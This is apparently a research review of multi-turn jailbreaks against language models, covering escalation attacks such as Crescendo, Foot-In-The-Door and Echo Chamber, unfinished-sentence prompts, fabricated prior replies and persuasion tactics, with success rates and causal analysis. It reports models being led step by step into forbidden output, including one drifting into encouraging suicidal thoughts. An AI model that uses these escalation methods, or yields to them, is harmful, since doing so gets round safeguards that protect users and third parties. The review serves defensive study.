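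In both experiments, the attacker wrote the model's earlier replies, as in a many-shot jailbreak, so neither reproduces a dependency-building attack. The fabricated text is presented as the model's own, whereas a contestant who pastes in a list presents it as hers. The single-message tests more closely resemble a user openly supplying a draft, and their high success rates suggest that supplied text can weaken refusal even when it isn't presented as the model's own. Neither study varied the size of the final request while keeping the supplied material the same, so they don't show whether a smaller request makes the model more likely to comply.

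### Unfinished sentences

The smallest partial answer is a sentence the user leaves unfinished. In *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models*, Kim, Park and Choi (2026) made a second version of each of 210 harmful questions, replacing the question mark with a comma and a short cue to continue. In the recipe case, "What is in the winning sauce?" might become "What is in the winning sauce, first,". They tested nine types of cue on small and medium-sized open models.

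Models gave at least slightly harmful answers to 26.4% of the complete questions and 38.4% of the incomplete ones. With a stricter threshold, halfway up the harm scale, the rates were 13.8% and 25.0%. When models refused an incomplete request, they usually finished the sentence first, which fits the idea that they continue the pattern before them, even if only for a few words.

The effect depends heavily on the chat template, the markers that show a model where the user's message ends and its own reply begins. Without the template, attacks on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded for 32.9% of complete questions and 57.9% of incomplete ones. Adding it almost eliminated the difference, with rates of 16.7% and 18.2%. For Qwen3-4B, adding the template widened the gap from 8 percentage points to 23. Chatbots normally use a template, so the results without one are weak evidence of what their users could achieve.

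Two types of cue, hypothetical and corrective (such as "Actually,"), made the models safer than the complete question did. Kim and colleagues suggest that a corrective word interrupts the flow of the sentence and leads the model to reconsider what came before, but they did not test this explanation. The pattern was less clear in GPT-4o, where the corrective cue's average harm score was 0.033, well within the range of 0.017 to 0.041 for all nine cues.

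### Are corrections especially effective?

An attacker might expect a model to have trouble leaving a mistake uncorrected. The result for corrective cues is evidence against the broad claim that any hint that something needs correcting makes a model more forthcoming. It is much weaker evidence about users who offer a faulty draft, because adding "Actually," to a question doesn't give the model an error to correct, such as a wrong ingredient.

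*ContextualJailbreak* offers some evidence in the other direction. Its search program framed dialogues in five ways, one of which presented the request as diagnosing a process that had gone wrong. That framing was the first to get nearly complete instructions for a request 43 times, compared with 21 to 41 times for the others. However, a different framing did best at the highest level of harm, and all the dialogues were fabricated. In the study by Chu and colleagues, where users supplied the text openly, asking the model to polish it produced harmful output only slightly more often than asking the model to extend it.

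So corrections can reveal more than confirmations, but these experiments don't show that models give corrections more readily. They also don't compare responses to a faulty draft and an accurate one on the same subject, which would be necessary to test that claim.

Researchers have made a similar comparison in human interviews. Hanns Scharff, a German interrogator in the Second World War, avoided direct questions and instead presented claims for prisoners to confirm or deny, according to the British security research centre CREST. In *Eliciting human intelligence* (Oleszkiewicz, 2016), volunteers played sources who knew about a planned terrorist attack and were only partly willing to talk. In an experiment with 119 of them, interviewers who used claims that included the correct answer obtained more new information than those who deliberately mixed correct and incorrect claims or those who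 asked direct questions. Sources in both groups that heard claims also underestimated how much they had revealed. Language models may behave differently.

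## How requests escalate over a conversation

A user can work towards the secret sauce recipe without supplying any ingredients. Suppose they ask the contest's assistant what makes a tomato sauce stand out, and it mentions savoury depth. They ask what adds that depth, and it suggests anchovy, parmesan or soy sauce. They ask which would impress the judges most, and it picks anchovy. After a few more questions like this, they ask it to write up the sauce it has been describing, with quantities for four people.

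Any contestant might ask the opening question. The assistant's answer joins the conversation history, and the next question builds on it by asking about "that depth". By the end, the user is asking for last year's winning recipe without naming it, though the assistant would have refused if the user had asked for it by name at the start. According to Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, the number of questions matters less in such attacks than how earlier turns change the interpretation of later ones.

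This user supplies no material, so the conversation escalates but is not a dependency-building attack. In most experiments on escalation, the attacker also draws the material out of the model.

### Why a single turn looks harmless

A filter that checks only the user's last message finds a request to write up a sauce, because the details of the sauce are earlier in the conversation. The reply looks like an ordinary recipe, so a filter that also checks the reply can flag it only if it has the secret recipe for comparison. The earlier turns contain even less evidence of a problem.

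Checking one turn at a time works better when the forbidden content is recognisable by itself, as instructions for making a weapon usually are. Russinovich and Salem found in manual tests that a separate filter sometimes caught harmful output after the model wrote it. In July 2025, they knew of no other defence against multi-turn jailbreaks.

### From road signs to Crescendo

The idea that small requests prepare the way for large ones comes from research on people. In 1966, the psychologists Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser published experiments on what they called the foot-in-the-door technique. *Foot-In-The-Door* (Weng, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which people who had first displayed a small sign supporting safe driving were much more inclined to put up a large, obtrusive one later. One explanation for this commitment effect is that people justify the small act to themselves,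 which lowers their resistance to a bigger one.

A language model has only the text of the conversation to go on, so it could behave like Freedman and Fraser's participants for quite different reasons.

Russinovich and Salem compare models with people when they explain Crescendo, the jailbreak they published with Ronen Eldan in 2024. The attacker starts with a harmless question on the topic, then asks the model to build on its own answers, moving a little closer to the forbidden output each time. In the automated version, GPT-4 writes each message based on the target model's last reply and changes its approach after a refusal. One judge model decides whether the output fulfils the forbidden task, and another reviews that judge's reasoning to catch successes it missed. The attack got GPT-4 to comply at least once with 49 of 50 harmful requests, compared with 43 for the next-best method. However,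 Crescendo's average success rate was only 56.2%.

To test whether the steps mattered, the researchers used a mild target, a paragraph containing a swear word. In the full sequence, they asked for a short history of English profanity, then a history of the swear word, then a paragraph using it.

| Requests sent | Success at the last one |
|---|---|
| History of the word | 36.2% |
| History of profanity, history of the word | 99.99% |
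| History of the word, paragraph | 17.3% |
| History of profanity, history of the word, paragraph | 99.9% |
| The same three, but the last request names the word | Under 1% |

Leaving out the opening request cut the success rate from 99.9% to 17.3%. Some of that drop is probably because the model usually refused the middle request when it came first.

Commitment doesn't easily explain the last row. The model had agreed to the same two requests as in the row above, yet it almost never complied when the final request named the word instead of referring back to it. In this test, the final request also had to avoid stating the sensitive part.

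Another of their experiments is weaker evidence for the comparison with people than they suggest. They gave Llama 2 70B a friendly sentence to continue, added increasingly angry context, and found that a swear word became more likely. The model hadn't agreed to anything, so the result fits a tendency to continue patterns better than it fits commitment.

### Escalation in twelve steps

Weng and colleagues followed the human experiments more literally. In their Foot-In-The-Door jailbreak, an assistant model writes a series of requests (twelve in the main experiment) that escalate in small steps from harmless to forbidden. When the target model refuses a request, the program deletes that request from the history. It then either tries a request of intermediate harmfulness or asks the target to bring its previous answer closer to what the user wanted.

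With three attempts per request, the attack succeeded on 94% of the 100 requests in JailbreakBench and 91% of 80 in HarmBench, averaged over seven models: five small open models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o judged whether each reply was harmful and whether it answered the request. The strongest other multi-turn attack tested averaged 59% on JailbreakBench and 55% on HarmBench, but the comparison did not include Crescendo.

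The headline figure of 94% reflects persistence after refusals as well as escalation. When the researchers removed the program's ways of recovering from a refusal, its success rate on JailbreakBench fell from 92% to 75% against Llama-3.1-8B and from 98% to 59% against Llama-3-8B.

The models' replies also became more harmful, with the average score rising from 2.32 out of 5 at the first step to 4.23 at the twelfth. Weng and colleagues take this as a sign that the models' safety training weakens over the conversation. But the requests became more harmful too, so the scores would have risen even if the models' willingness to comply had stayed the same.

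### Large differences between models

In *Automating Deception*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2025) made a more direct comparison by sending each harmful request both alone and at the end of a conversation. They had GPT-5 write 1,500 five-message scenarios, 1,000 about illegal activities and 500 about offensive content. In each scenario, the earlier messages build up a plausible reason for the harmful request in the last one. Gemini 1.5 Flash judged the replies and agreed with human reviewers 98% of the time.

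| Model | Illegal activities: alone | With history | Offensive content: alone | With history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.7% | 33.5% | 88.0% | 97.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.4% | 59.4% | 73.8% | 66.0% |
| GPT-5 | 28.9% | 43.9% | 78.8% | 84.6% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 11.6% | 24.1% | 78.8% | 68.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 11.8% | 14.4% | 71.2% | 80.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.1% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

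On illegal activities, the conversation history helped the attacker against all five OpenAI models, by as much as 32.8 percentage points. It made almost no difference to Claude 3 Haiku or Gemini 2.5 Flash. The results for offensive content are mixed, and the history made GPT-4o and GPT-5 Mini less likely to comply. The middle messages in those scenarios mostly express confusion, so they contain little escalation to measure.

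Kumarappan and Mujoo attribute the differences to how each company's models handle context. The study tested one model from Anthropic and one from Google, so it can't show whether the resistance extends to other models in either family. It also didn't test an unrelated conversation of the same length, so some of the effect could come from having a conversation history, whatever its content.

One proposed defence is pretext stripping, in which the safety system judges the last message again without the conversation history. This suits the scenarios in the paper that proposed it, where the last message states the harmful request in full. It would be much less useful against Crescendo, where the last message may ask the model to make "it" more persuasive.

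Echo Chamber, the attack by Alobaid and colleagues at the security company NeuralTrust, is closer to dependency-building. The attacker plants suggestive fragments in the conversation, gets the model to fill in what is missing, then picks out the most useful part of the reply and asks for more detail on it. The team tested the attack on 12 harmful tasks against seven models from the GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2 generations, all of which had refused the direct requests. It succeeded 45.0% of the time, compared with 28.6% for Crescendo and 9.5% for a well-known single-turn jailbreak.

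Each model faced only 12 tasks, so one task shifts its score by about eight points. Crescendo also did better than Echo Chamber on fraud and identity theft, 66.7% to 50.0%. Echo Chamber differs from Crescendo in several ways, so its higher overall rate can't be attributed to the planted fragments.

Success rates still vary widely among newer target models. In *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* (Wei, Lee and Erichson, 2026), one automated attack of up to five turns succeeded on 80.5% of requests against Llama-3.3-70B, 46.5% against Gemini 3.8 Flash and 13.8% against GPT-5.6 Luna.

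### Does the history cause compliance?

A request that succeeds after five turns might also have succeeded without them. To find out what those turns contribute, researchers have to change them while keeping the final request the same.

In *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered role-play conversations that led up to a forbidden request. Shuffling the earlier scenes substantially reduced compliance, even though the content was the same. Cutting the scenes short also reduced it, as did inserting a refusal, especially late in the conversation. These results are causal evidence that the content and order of earlier turns affect whether a model complies. They don't show that the gradual rise in harmfulness is responsible, because shuffling also makes the story less coherent.

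The history also accounted for only part of the attack's success. On Llama-3-8B, the full method succeeded on 94% of JailbreakBench requests, and removing the history lowered that by 25.5 points. The rest of the method, which softens the request's wording and gives the model an expert role, was enough for most of the successes.

A conversation's history can also affect how safely a model replies when the requests don't escalate. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, models' replies sometimes became less safe even when the pressure in the user's messages had not increased.

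Researchers have proposed three main explanations for the effect of conversation history: that models stay consistent with their earlier replies, that they respond mostly to recent text, and that the conversation moves their internal state away from refusal.

### Consistency with earlier replies

If models tend to stay consistent, one that has just complied should be more likely to comply again. Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, measured this on three open models, using conversations made up of questions on similar topics. For refusal, their measure adds two probabilities:

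P(refuses | refused the previous question) + P(complies | complied with the previous question)

The sum is 1 if the previous turn makes no difference, because the model is then equally likely to refuse after refusing as after complying. A sum above 1 means that the model tends to repeat its previous behavior. The sums were 1.57 and 1.59 on the two sets of sensitive questions, higher than for sycophancy or factual errors. On one set, models refused 90% of the time after a refusal, but only 33% of the time after complying.

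However, much of this may come from the questions themselves. A model that refuses one question about a dangerous topic is likely to refuse a similar one whether or not it has seen its own refusal. When the researchers compared Llama-3.1-8B's replies to the same question after a refusal and after compliance, the sums were only 1.17 and 1.05. Consistency still seems to have some effect, but a much smaller one than the first figures suggest.

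Li, Zhang and colleagues inserted refusals into the conversation history and found that they made further refusals more likely. This is better causal evidence because the researchers chose where to put the refusals. The effect also helps explain why attack programs such as Foot-In-The-Door delete refused requests.

Escalation seems to work even when the model didn't write the earlier replies. Weng and colleagues copied whole conversations from successful attacks on Llama-3.1-8B into other models, and the attack still succeeded 76% of the time on a Mistral model and 70% on GPT-4o mini. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) merged each of five Crescendo conversations into a single user message, so that nothing marked the earlier replies as the model's own. The model's internal representation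 of the final reply hardly changed, and the merged version generally still worked. The model may therefore be staying consistent with whatever text is in its context window, whether or not it wrote that text.

A model can apparently be influenced by another model's agreement, which weakens the comparison with people. The participants in the road-sign experiment had agreed to the small sign themselves.

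### Attention to recent text

The early turns of an attack might matter mainly because they help the attacker reach the later ones. Wei and colleagues tested this by deleting the earliest messages from successful attacks and sending the remaining ones, unchanged, in a new conversation. The model wrote fresh replies. If the original attack reached a harm score of v, and its last k messages alone reach v_k, the effective horizon is

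H = min{k : v_k ≥ v − ε}

where ε is a small allowed drop in the score. H is the smallest number of final messages that gets the attacker about as far as the whole conversation did.

Across 111 successful five-turn attacks, the effective horizon, which is the shortest sequence of messages that still works, averaged 51% of the conversation, so about half the messages could be removed. In two-turn attacks, the second message alone was enough in 54% of cases for one attack method and 64% for the other. This measure may overstate how much of a conversation can be removed, because it takes the shortest sequence that works, and a sequence may succeed by chance when rerun.

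Foot-In-The-Door shows a similar pattern. Its attack stayed effective when Weng and colleagues kept only the later requests, but became much less effective when they kept the early requests and skipped from those to the final one. If an initial small commitment were the main cause, keeping the early requests should have preserved more of the effect. The requests just before the forbidden one seem to matter most, although Crescendo's profanity test shows that an opening request can still be essential in a short sequence.

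Deleting messages and rerunning the rest of the conversation provides causal evidence that much of the early history is often unnecessary, but it doesn't show what happens inside the model. One proposed explanation involves attention, which determines how much each earlier token contributes as the model processes a new one. If attention shifts from the sensitive part of the conversation to the latest harmless-looking message, the model may be less likely to refuse.

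*Attention Slipping* (2025) reports such a shift in four open models. In Gemma2-9B, the median share of attention on the unsafe request fell from about 0.8 to 0.3 as the attack took effect. But the attack adds an optimised string of tokens to a single message, so the result is only indirect evidence for an explanation of escalating conversations.

### Drift in the model's internal state

Li, Zhang and colleagues ran a multi-turn attack on Llama-3-8B and tracked a direction in the model's activations that earlier work had linked to refusal. The signal in the final layer was 0.13 after the first turn, 0.08 after the second and about −0.01 after the third, compared with 2.35 for a direct harmful request.

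In this attack, the refusal signal falls at every turn, but about 94% of the decline happens at the first, before any gradual escalation. That turn already contains the softened request and the expert role, which probably account for most of the change. Earlier researchers found that suppressing the refusal direction eliminates refusals, so the fall could plausibly cause compliance. However, Li, Zhang and colleagues only observed the fall and did not test whether restoring the signal during a conversation would bring the refusals back.

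Bullwinkel and colleagues tested how a model's representation of a harmful reply changes when more of the preceding conversation is included. They trained classifiers on the model's activations from single-turn examples to distinguish harmful replies from harmless ones. The classifiers were more than 99% accurate on such examples. The researchers then applied the classifiers to the final replies of the five Crescendo conversations. As they restored more of the history, the classifiers generally labelled less of the reply as harmful, usually with a sharp drop when the first earlier turn was restored. The reply's wording stayed the same, so the history caused the change in representation. The experiment doesn't establish whether that change caused the model to comply, and the classifiers may have detected some difference other than harmfulness.

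In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, Husieva and Alvarez (2026) studied three open models under three kinds of attack, including Crescendo. They measured how well the activations at the end of the user's message separated harmful conversations from harmless ones. The separation generally improved in later turns and was clearest when the model had the full history, which is evidence against the idea that escalation hides the harm from the model. They suggest that the separation may improve simply because later messages are more explicit about the harmful goal.

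The two findings are compatible. Bullwinkel and colleagues examined the model's reply with classifiers trained on single turns, while Husieva and Alvarez got their clearest signal from the user's messages, using a direction learned from multi-turn attacks. A model may represent a conversation as harmful in a way that single-turn classifiers miss, and still not refuse. Husieva and Alvarez also found that harmfulness was only weakly aligned with a direction associated with attack success. Their analysis is correlational, so it doesn't show that this weak alignment is why the attacks work.

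In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) identified a direction in the activations of three open models that measures how far a model is from its usual assistant persona. Some conversations moved models far from that persona. In one, Llama 3.3 70B gradually drifted as it talked to a simulated user in distress, and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. Keeping the activations within their normal range along this direction made harmful replies less frequent without reducing the models' capabilities. It also helped against jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character.

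This is causal evidence that persona drift contributes to some harmful replies, but it may not apply to the sauce conversation. Lu and colleagues found that drift was common when users were emotionally vulnerable or pressed the model to reflect on its own workings. How-to questions and other bounded tasks kept models close to their usual persona, and the sauce conversation consists entirely of how-to questions about ingredients and quantities.

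## Which ingredient raises compliance

Suppose the contest's assistant refuses when a user asks outright for the secret recipe, but gives it up at the end of a dependency-building conversation. The argument that the attack's design made the difference has three premises:

1. Supplying information makes a model more likely to comply.
2. A model that has already agreed to something related is more likely to agree again.
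3. Requests that rise in order achieve more than the same number of requests without that order.

Any of these premises could be true without the others. The attack might also have worked simply because a longer conversation gives the attacker more chances. To test a premise, researchers have to change one ingredient and hold the rest fixed, and few experiments do this.

### Supplied information

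*Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest relevant experiment. The team tested seven principles of persuasion from psychology on Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, with each model set to reason before replying. Every conversation asked for help making one of six regulated substances, which the team chose because models sometimes refused and sometimes helped with them. For each principle, they wrote one prompt that used it and a control that didn't. They ran 500 conversations for every combination of model, substance, principle and prompt, 126,000 in all. Overall, persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%.

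Two of the principles bear directly on dependency-building:

| Principle | Control | Persuasive version | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | The user shares a photo of instructions for a related substance, then makes the request | The same, but the user says they wrote the instructions out by hand | 24% → 31% |
| Commitment | The user makes the request alone | The user makes the request after getting a full answer about an easier, related substance | 47% → 83% |

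The user supplies instructions in both versions of the reciprocity test, and only the effort the user claims to have made differs. The seven-point rise therefore measures the effect of a bigger favour. The test can't show the effect of supplying instructions, because neither version leaves them out.

A rough comparison of the two rows suggests that supplied information can even lower compliance. For the same substances, the same models complied with the bare request 47% of the time and with the request plus a photo of related instructions 24% of the time. The prompts also differ in length and wording, so the study's design doesn't support a firm conclusion. Unlike a list of sauce ingredients, drug-making instructions may have made the user look more suspicious.

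Supplied arguments seem to have worked better in the experiment in *LLM-Based Persuasion Enables Guardrail Override in Frontier LLMs* (Nogueira, Almeida and colleagues, 2026). One model played a user who wanted an essay against a scientific or historical consensus, such as a case for a flat earth. The user asked for the whole essay in the first turn, without building up to it in small steps, and gave a new argument in each of the next three turns. If the other model kept refusing, the user asked for the essay in the voice of a fictional character.

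When Claude Opus 4.7 played both parts, it wrote the essay in 39 of 60 conversations. Compliance depended heavily on the topic. The model wrote all ten essays on creationism, all ten on a flat earth and all ten denying human-caused climate change, but none denying the Holocaust. Grok 4.20 wrote the essay in only 11% of its conversations.

These conversations show that a model can give in without escalation, but not that the supplied arguments were responsible, because the user also applied pressure and switched to fiction. A useful control would have been a user who asked five times without offering any arguments.

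The fabricated answers in *Response Attack* are stronger evidence that content matters, but the attacker passed them off as the model's own words instead of supplying them openly.

### Earlier agreement

Commitment raised compliance by 36 percentage points, the largest increase of the seven principles. The persuasive version differs from the control in three ways: there is an earlier turn, the model appears to have agreed to a similar request, and the conversation history contains a related answer that the model can adapt. The test therefore can't separate the effect of the agreement from the effect of the answer's content.

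*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) describes the earlier compliance as scripted, so the model may not have agreed to anything. If it didn't, it read a history in which it seemed to have agreed, much as in an attack with fabricated replies.

In the reciprocity tests, compliance was 24% to 31% when the user supplied related instructions. In another test, it was 83% when a related answer was attributed to the model. If the content alone were responsible, these figures should be closer together. The gap favours agreement, or the appearance of it, as the explanation, although the comparison is again between tests with different prompts. Meincke and colleagues warn against ranking the principles by these results, because the size of each effect depended heavily on how they worded the principle.

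Jordan's own experiment is evidence against the broader idea that any earlier cooperation raises compliance. It tested the door-in-the-face technique, in which someone makes a large request, gets refused, and then asks for less. Nine models received the same small request in different conditions: alone, after a harmless factual question on the same subject, and after a larger version that the researcher had written to provoke a refusal. The table shows how often each model complied with the small request.

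| Model | Asked alone | After a harmless question | After the larger request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 0.0% | 17.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 0.3% | 32.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 4.7% | 37.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% |
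| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 3.7% | 12.0% |

The harmless question lowered compliance on all nine models, by 17.8 percentage points when pooled.

However, the 60 small requests were all of one narrow kind, asking the model to name the institution of some type that it thought was worst. One asked which advertising agency is most complacent about problems it has known about for years. The matching harmless question asked what services advertising agencies offer, and the larger request asked for a ranking of every agency that claimed to be objectively correct and called anyone who disagreed a fool or brainwashed. Jordan kept only requests that Claude Opus 5 had refused at least once in four tries. A model that declines to single out an advertising agency is probably avoiding an unfair judgement, which is different from withholding dangerous instructions.

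Even so, the choice of models probably doesn't explain why the two studies got opposite results, because the nine models include all three that Meincke and colleagues tested. On those three, a harmless question lowered compliance and an answer to an easier drug question raised it. A plausible explanation is that an earlier request raises compliance only if it resembles the later one. Explaining how to make one substance sets a precedent for explaining another, but listing an agency's services sets no precedent for criticising it and may steer the model towards neutral facts. Neither study tested this by varying how similar the two requests were.

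This matters for attacks that begin with general chat. In the recipe case, an opening question about tomato sauces might not raise compliance by itself, and the assistant's later corrections to the ingredient list might account for most of the increase.

The results in the last column only partly fit the idea that models simply stay consistent with their earlier replies. A consistent model should refuse the smaller request more often after refusing the larger one. Three models did, but four of the Claude models complied more often, and the other two changed little. Jordan also tested a refused request on an unrelated topic before the small one. Compliance was lower than after the related request on every model, so retreating to a smaller version of the same request seems to increase compliance somewhat, apart from any effect of the refusal itself.

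The retreat didn't significantly raise any model's compliance with requests that six of the models had refused in public benchmarks, and Claude Opus 5's compliance fell by 13.3 points. Most of those requests, like most requests in a dependency-building attack, were for something usable, such as instructions or code.

### The order of the steps

Li, Wulianghai and colleagues compared three ways of making the same forbidden requests. In the direct condition, the attacker asked once. In the persistence condition, the attacker reworded the request after each refusal, up to a fixed number of times. In the escalation condition, which followed the Foot-In-The-Door method, the attacker began with safe, related topics and worked up to the request.

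| Target model | Direct request | Persistence | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 34% | 37% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5% | 9% | 44% |

Persistence added only two to six percentage points, so conversation length alone can't explain why escalation works. But the two kinds of conversation differ in their history as well as their order. A persistent user accumulates refusals, and inserted refusals are known to make further refusals more likely. An escalating user accumulates answers, which contain both earlier agreement and related material. The table is therefore good evidence that escalation as a whole works, but only weak evidence about the effect of any one part.

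The survey's second experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of order. Before each forbidden request, the attacker asked preliminary questions labeled by how harmful they were. The number of turns was the same whether the questions became steadily more harmful, stayed mild, or came in random order.

| Target model | Steady rise | Mild questions repeated | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 96% | 96% | 24% |
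| Vicuna-13B | 100% | 100% | 28% |
| Mistral | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| ChatGLM | 74% | 66% | 60% |
| Qwen2 | 100% | 96% | 94% |
| Llama-3 | 82% | 46% | 48% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 72% | 48% | 66% |

According to the survey's summary, the steady rise had the highest success rate across all the models, but repeating mild questions worked exactly as well on both Vicuna models, and a random order worked as well on Mistral. Several other gaps are small, and since every rate is a multiple of two percentage points, there may have been only about 50 requests per model. The clearest support for escalation comes from Llama-3, where the steady rise beat both alternatives by more than 30 points. Order therefore seems to matter much on only some of these seven models, all of which are now old.

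When escalating order does help, much of the benefit may come from the last question before the forbidden request. In a steady rise, that question is the most harmful of the preliminary ones, whereas a random order can put a mild one there. This fits Wei and colleagues' finding that successful attacks often work without their early messages. They add that those messages may have helped the attacker find the later ones, so an early turn can help the attacker, who learns from the reply, without making the model more likely to comply.

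The size of the escalation effect also depends on the judge. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reran published attacks under common conditions. Against GPT-4o, Foot-In-The-Door succeeded on 86.8% of requests by its own judge, but on only 17.6% when three judges had to agree. Crescendo fell much less, from 74.2% to 64.8%. These drops are a reason for caution about the survey's 71% for escalation on GPT-4o. A stricter judge might lower the direct and persistence rates too, so escalation could still have the highest rate, but by a smaller margin.

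Newer models resist these methods much better. *SEMA-Auto* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Foot-In-The-Door succeeded on 10.7% of HarmBench requests against GPT-5.4 and 1.3% against GPT-6 Astra. For Crescendo, the rates were 9.4% and 3.8%. Both models are still vulnerable to other multi-turn attacks, since an attacking model that the team trained against each target reached 53.5% and 38.4%. The low rates for the older methods mean that experiments on Vicuna or Llama-3 are a poor guide to which ingredients matter now.

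### More turns or more tries?

A sceptic could say that multi-turn jailbreaks mostly work because the attacker gets several tries. If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of n tries succeeds is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The comparison between single-turn and multi-turn attacks in *AutoAdv* (2025) can't show that the conversation itself contributed anything, because repeated tries alone might produce a similar gain. The automated attack succeeded 35% of the time with a single turn and 86% within five turns. The paper attributes the difference to adapting and steering the conversation, but five independent tries at 35% would succeed 1 − 0.65^5 ≈ 88% of the time. That is an upper limit, since some requests are harder than others and a model that refuses one of those once will often refuse it again.

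The rule for counting successes can have just as large an effect. Feng and colleagues scored the same kinds of attack by the final reply alone and by the best of up to ten replies. For an automated attack called GOAT, the average success rate over five models was 17.6% when they scored the final reply and 63.0% when they scored the best one. For Crescendo, it rose only from 42.8% to 47.9%. Neither rule is clearly right, because scoring the best reply gives long attacks more chances to succeed, while scoring only the final reply misses cases where the model reveals something and then goes back to refusing.

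Extra turns also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. Many attack programs check each reply with a judge model and stop as soon as it labels one a success. Feng and colleagues point out that such judges can label the same reply differently, so a program that stops at the first success will tend to record false successes.

Some direct comparisons support the sceptic. *David vs. Goliath* (2026) trained one AI agent to manipulate another, either in a single message or over up to three turns. On the hardest tasks, the peak success rate was 73.1% with a single message and 77.4% with up to three turns. The single-message attacker had a larger text budget but wrote similarly short messages. In that study, one well-chosen instruction was nearly as effective as a conversation, though three turns leave little room for gradual escalation.

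*MultiBreak* (2026) suggests the opposite. It compared multi-turn conversations with single adversarial prompts that had the same harmful goals, allowing one attempt each, and the conversations succeeded more often. But a separate program wrote the single prompts, so writing quality could explain part of the difference.

Zhang and colleagues also found that tighter limits on attempts affect some attacks far more than others. They cut the maximum number of exchanges from 50 to 10 and ruled out restarts. Against GPT-4o, the success rate of one attack that normally switches between several approaches fell from 64.8% to 30.8%. Foot-In-The-Door fell only from 86.8% to 79.3%, and Crescendo rose slightly, from 74.2% to 79.3%. The two escalation attacks evidently don't need a large search to succeed, according to their own judges.

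Asking again barely helped in the survey's persistence tests, but this doesn't settle the sceptic's objection, because the repeated requests came in the same conversation, after the model had already refused. Someone who wants more tries can open a new session each time. With a 34% chance per try, at least one of two independent attempts against Llama-3 would succeed 56% of the time, well above the 37% observed when requests were repeated in one conversation. Either the earlier refusals made later ones more likely, or the same hard requests failed every time.

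The survey shows that escalation beats nagging within one conversation, but not that it beats starting again in a fresh session. For GPT-4o, ten independent attempts with a 12% chance of success each would succeed at least once about 72% of the time, roughly the same as escalation's 71%. Real attempts would do worse because requests vary in difficulty, but the survey didn't test fresh sessions, so it's unclear how much worse.

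Extra attempts can't explain the whole effect, though. In the commitment test, the model answered the target request only once in each version, and compliance still rose by 36 points. In the survey's second experiment, all three arrangements had the same number of turns, and the steadily escalating one still did much better on Llama-3. Probably, extra attempts inflate many headline figures and the content of the conversation history also has an effect, which varies between models.

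Combining repetition with conversation can also raise compliance. In tests of Feng and colleagues' trained attacker against Claude Haiku 4.5, a single conversation succeeded on 66.0% of requests, and at least one of ten separate conversations succeeded on 95.6%.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies varies supplied material and escalation independently. An experiment that did would need four conditions, which could look like this in the recipe case:

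| | Requests don't escalate | Requests escalate |
|---|---|---|
| **No supplied list** | The user keeps asking for the secret recipe | The user moves from general questions to ingredients and then quantities |
| **Supplied list** | The user pastes in a partial list and keeps asking for the secret recipe | The user pastes in the list, asks for corrections, and then asks for quantities |

The bottom-right condition is the dependency-building attack. Comparing it with the condition above it shows what the list adds to an escalating conversation. To find out whether the ingredients strengthen each other, researchers would calculate the interaction from the four success rates:

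I = (p_both − p_escalation) − (p_material − p_neither)

If I is zero, the two effects add up. If it is positive, supplied material helps more when the requests also escalate, which is a good reason to treat the combination as an attack in its own right. If it is negative, one ingredient makes the other partly redundant. With 500 conversations in each condition, the standard error of I would be at most about 4.5 percentage points, assuming the conversations are independent. Jordan's analysis found that most of the variation in the effect was between requests, which suggests using many different requests rather than many runs of a few.

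The final request is the hardest part to control. In Crescendo's profanity test, naming the swear word in the last message made the attack fail. If the escalating user says "now add the quantities" while the persistent user names the secret recipe, the wording alone could account for the whole difference in compliance. The researchers would have to keep the last message the same in all four conditions or vary its wording as a third factor.

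Experiments would also need to control for who wrote the list, because the assistant soon provides one even when an escalating user supplies nothing. Placing the same list at the same point in the history, sometimes in the user's message and sometimes in the assistant's reply, would separate the effect of the information from the effect of the assistant's apparent agreement. The judge should also see the list, so that it scores only what the assistant adds. A further group of single requests, each in a new conversation and as many as there are turns in the longer conversations, would test whether the longer conversations succeed only because they allow more attempts.

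The experiment should use current models and requests that those models sometimes refuse and sometimes grant. If a model refuses almost everything, as GPT-6 Astra did under the older escalation attacks, there is too little compliance to compare. A pilot like the one Meincke and colleagues ran could find suitable requests. They needn't be dangerous, and could instead ask for something the model is meant to withhold, such as a sauce recipe in its system prompt.

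## The pattern in recorded misuse

Recorded attacks can show whether real attackers combine supplied material with escalation, and how well the three-part definition fits what those attackers do. They can't replace the missing experiment, because nobody reran them with one ingredient removed.

### The intrusion in Mexico

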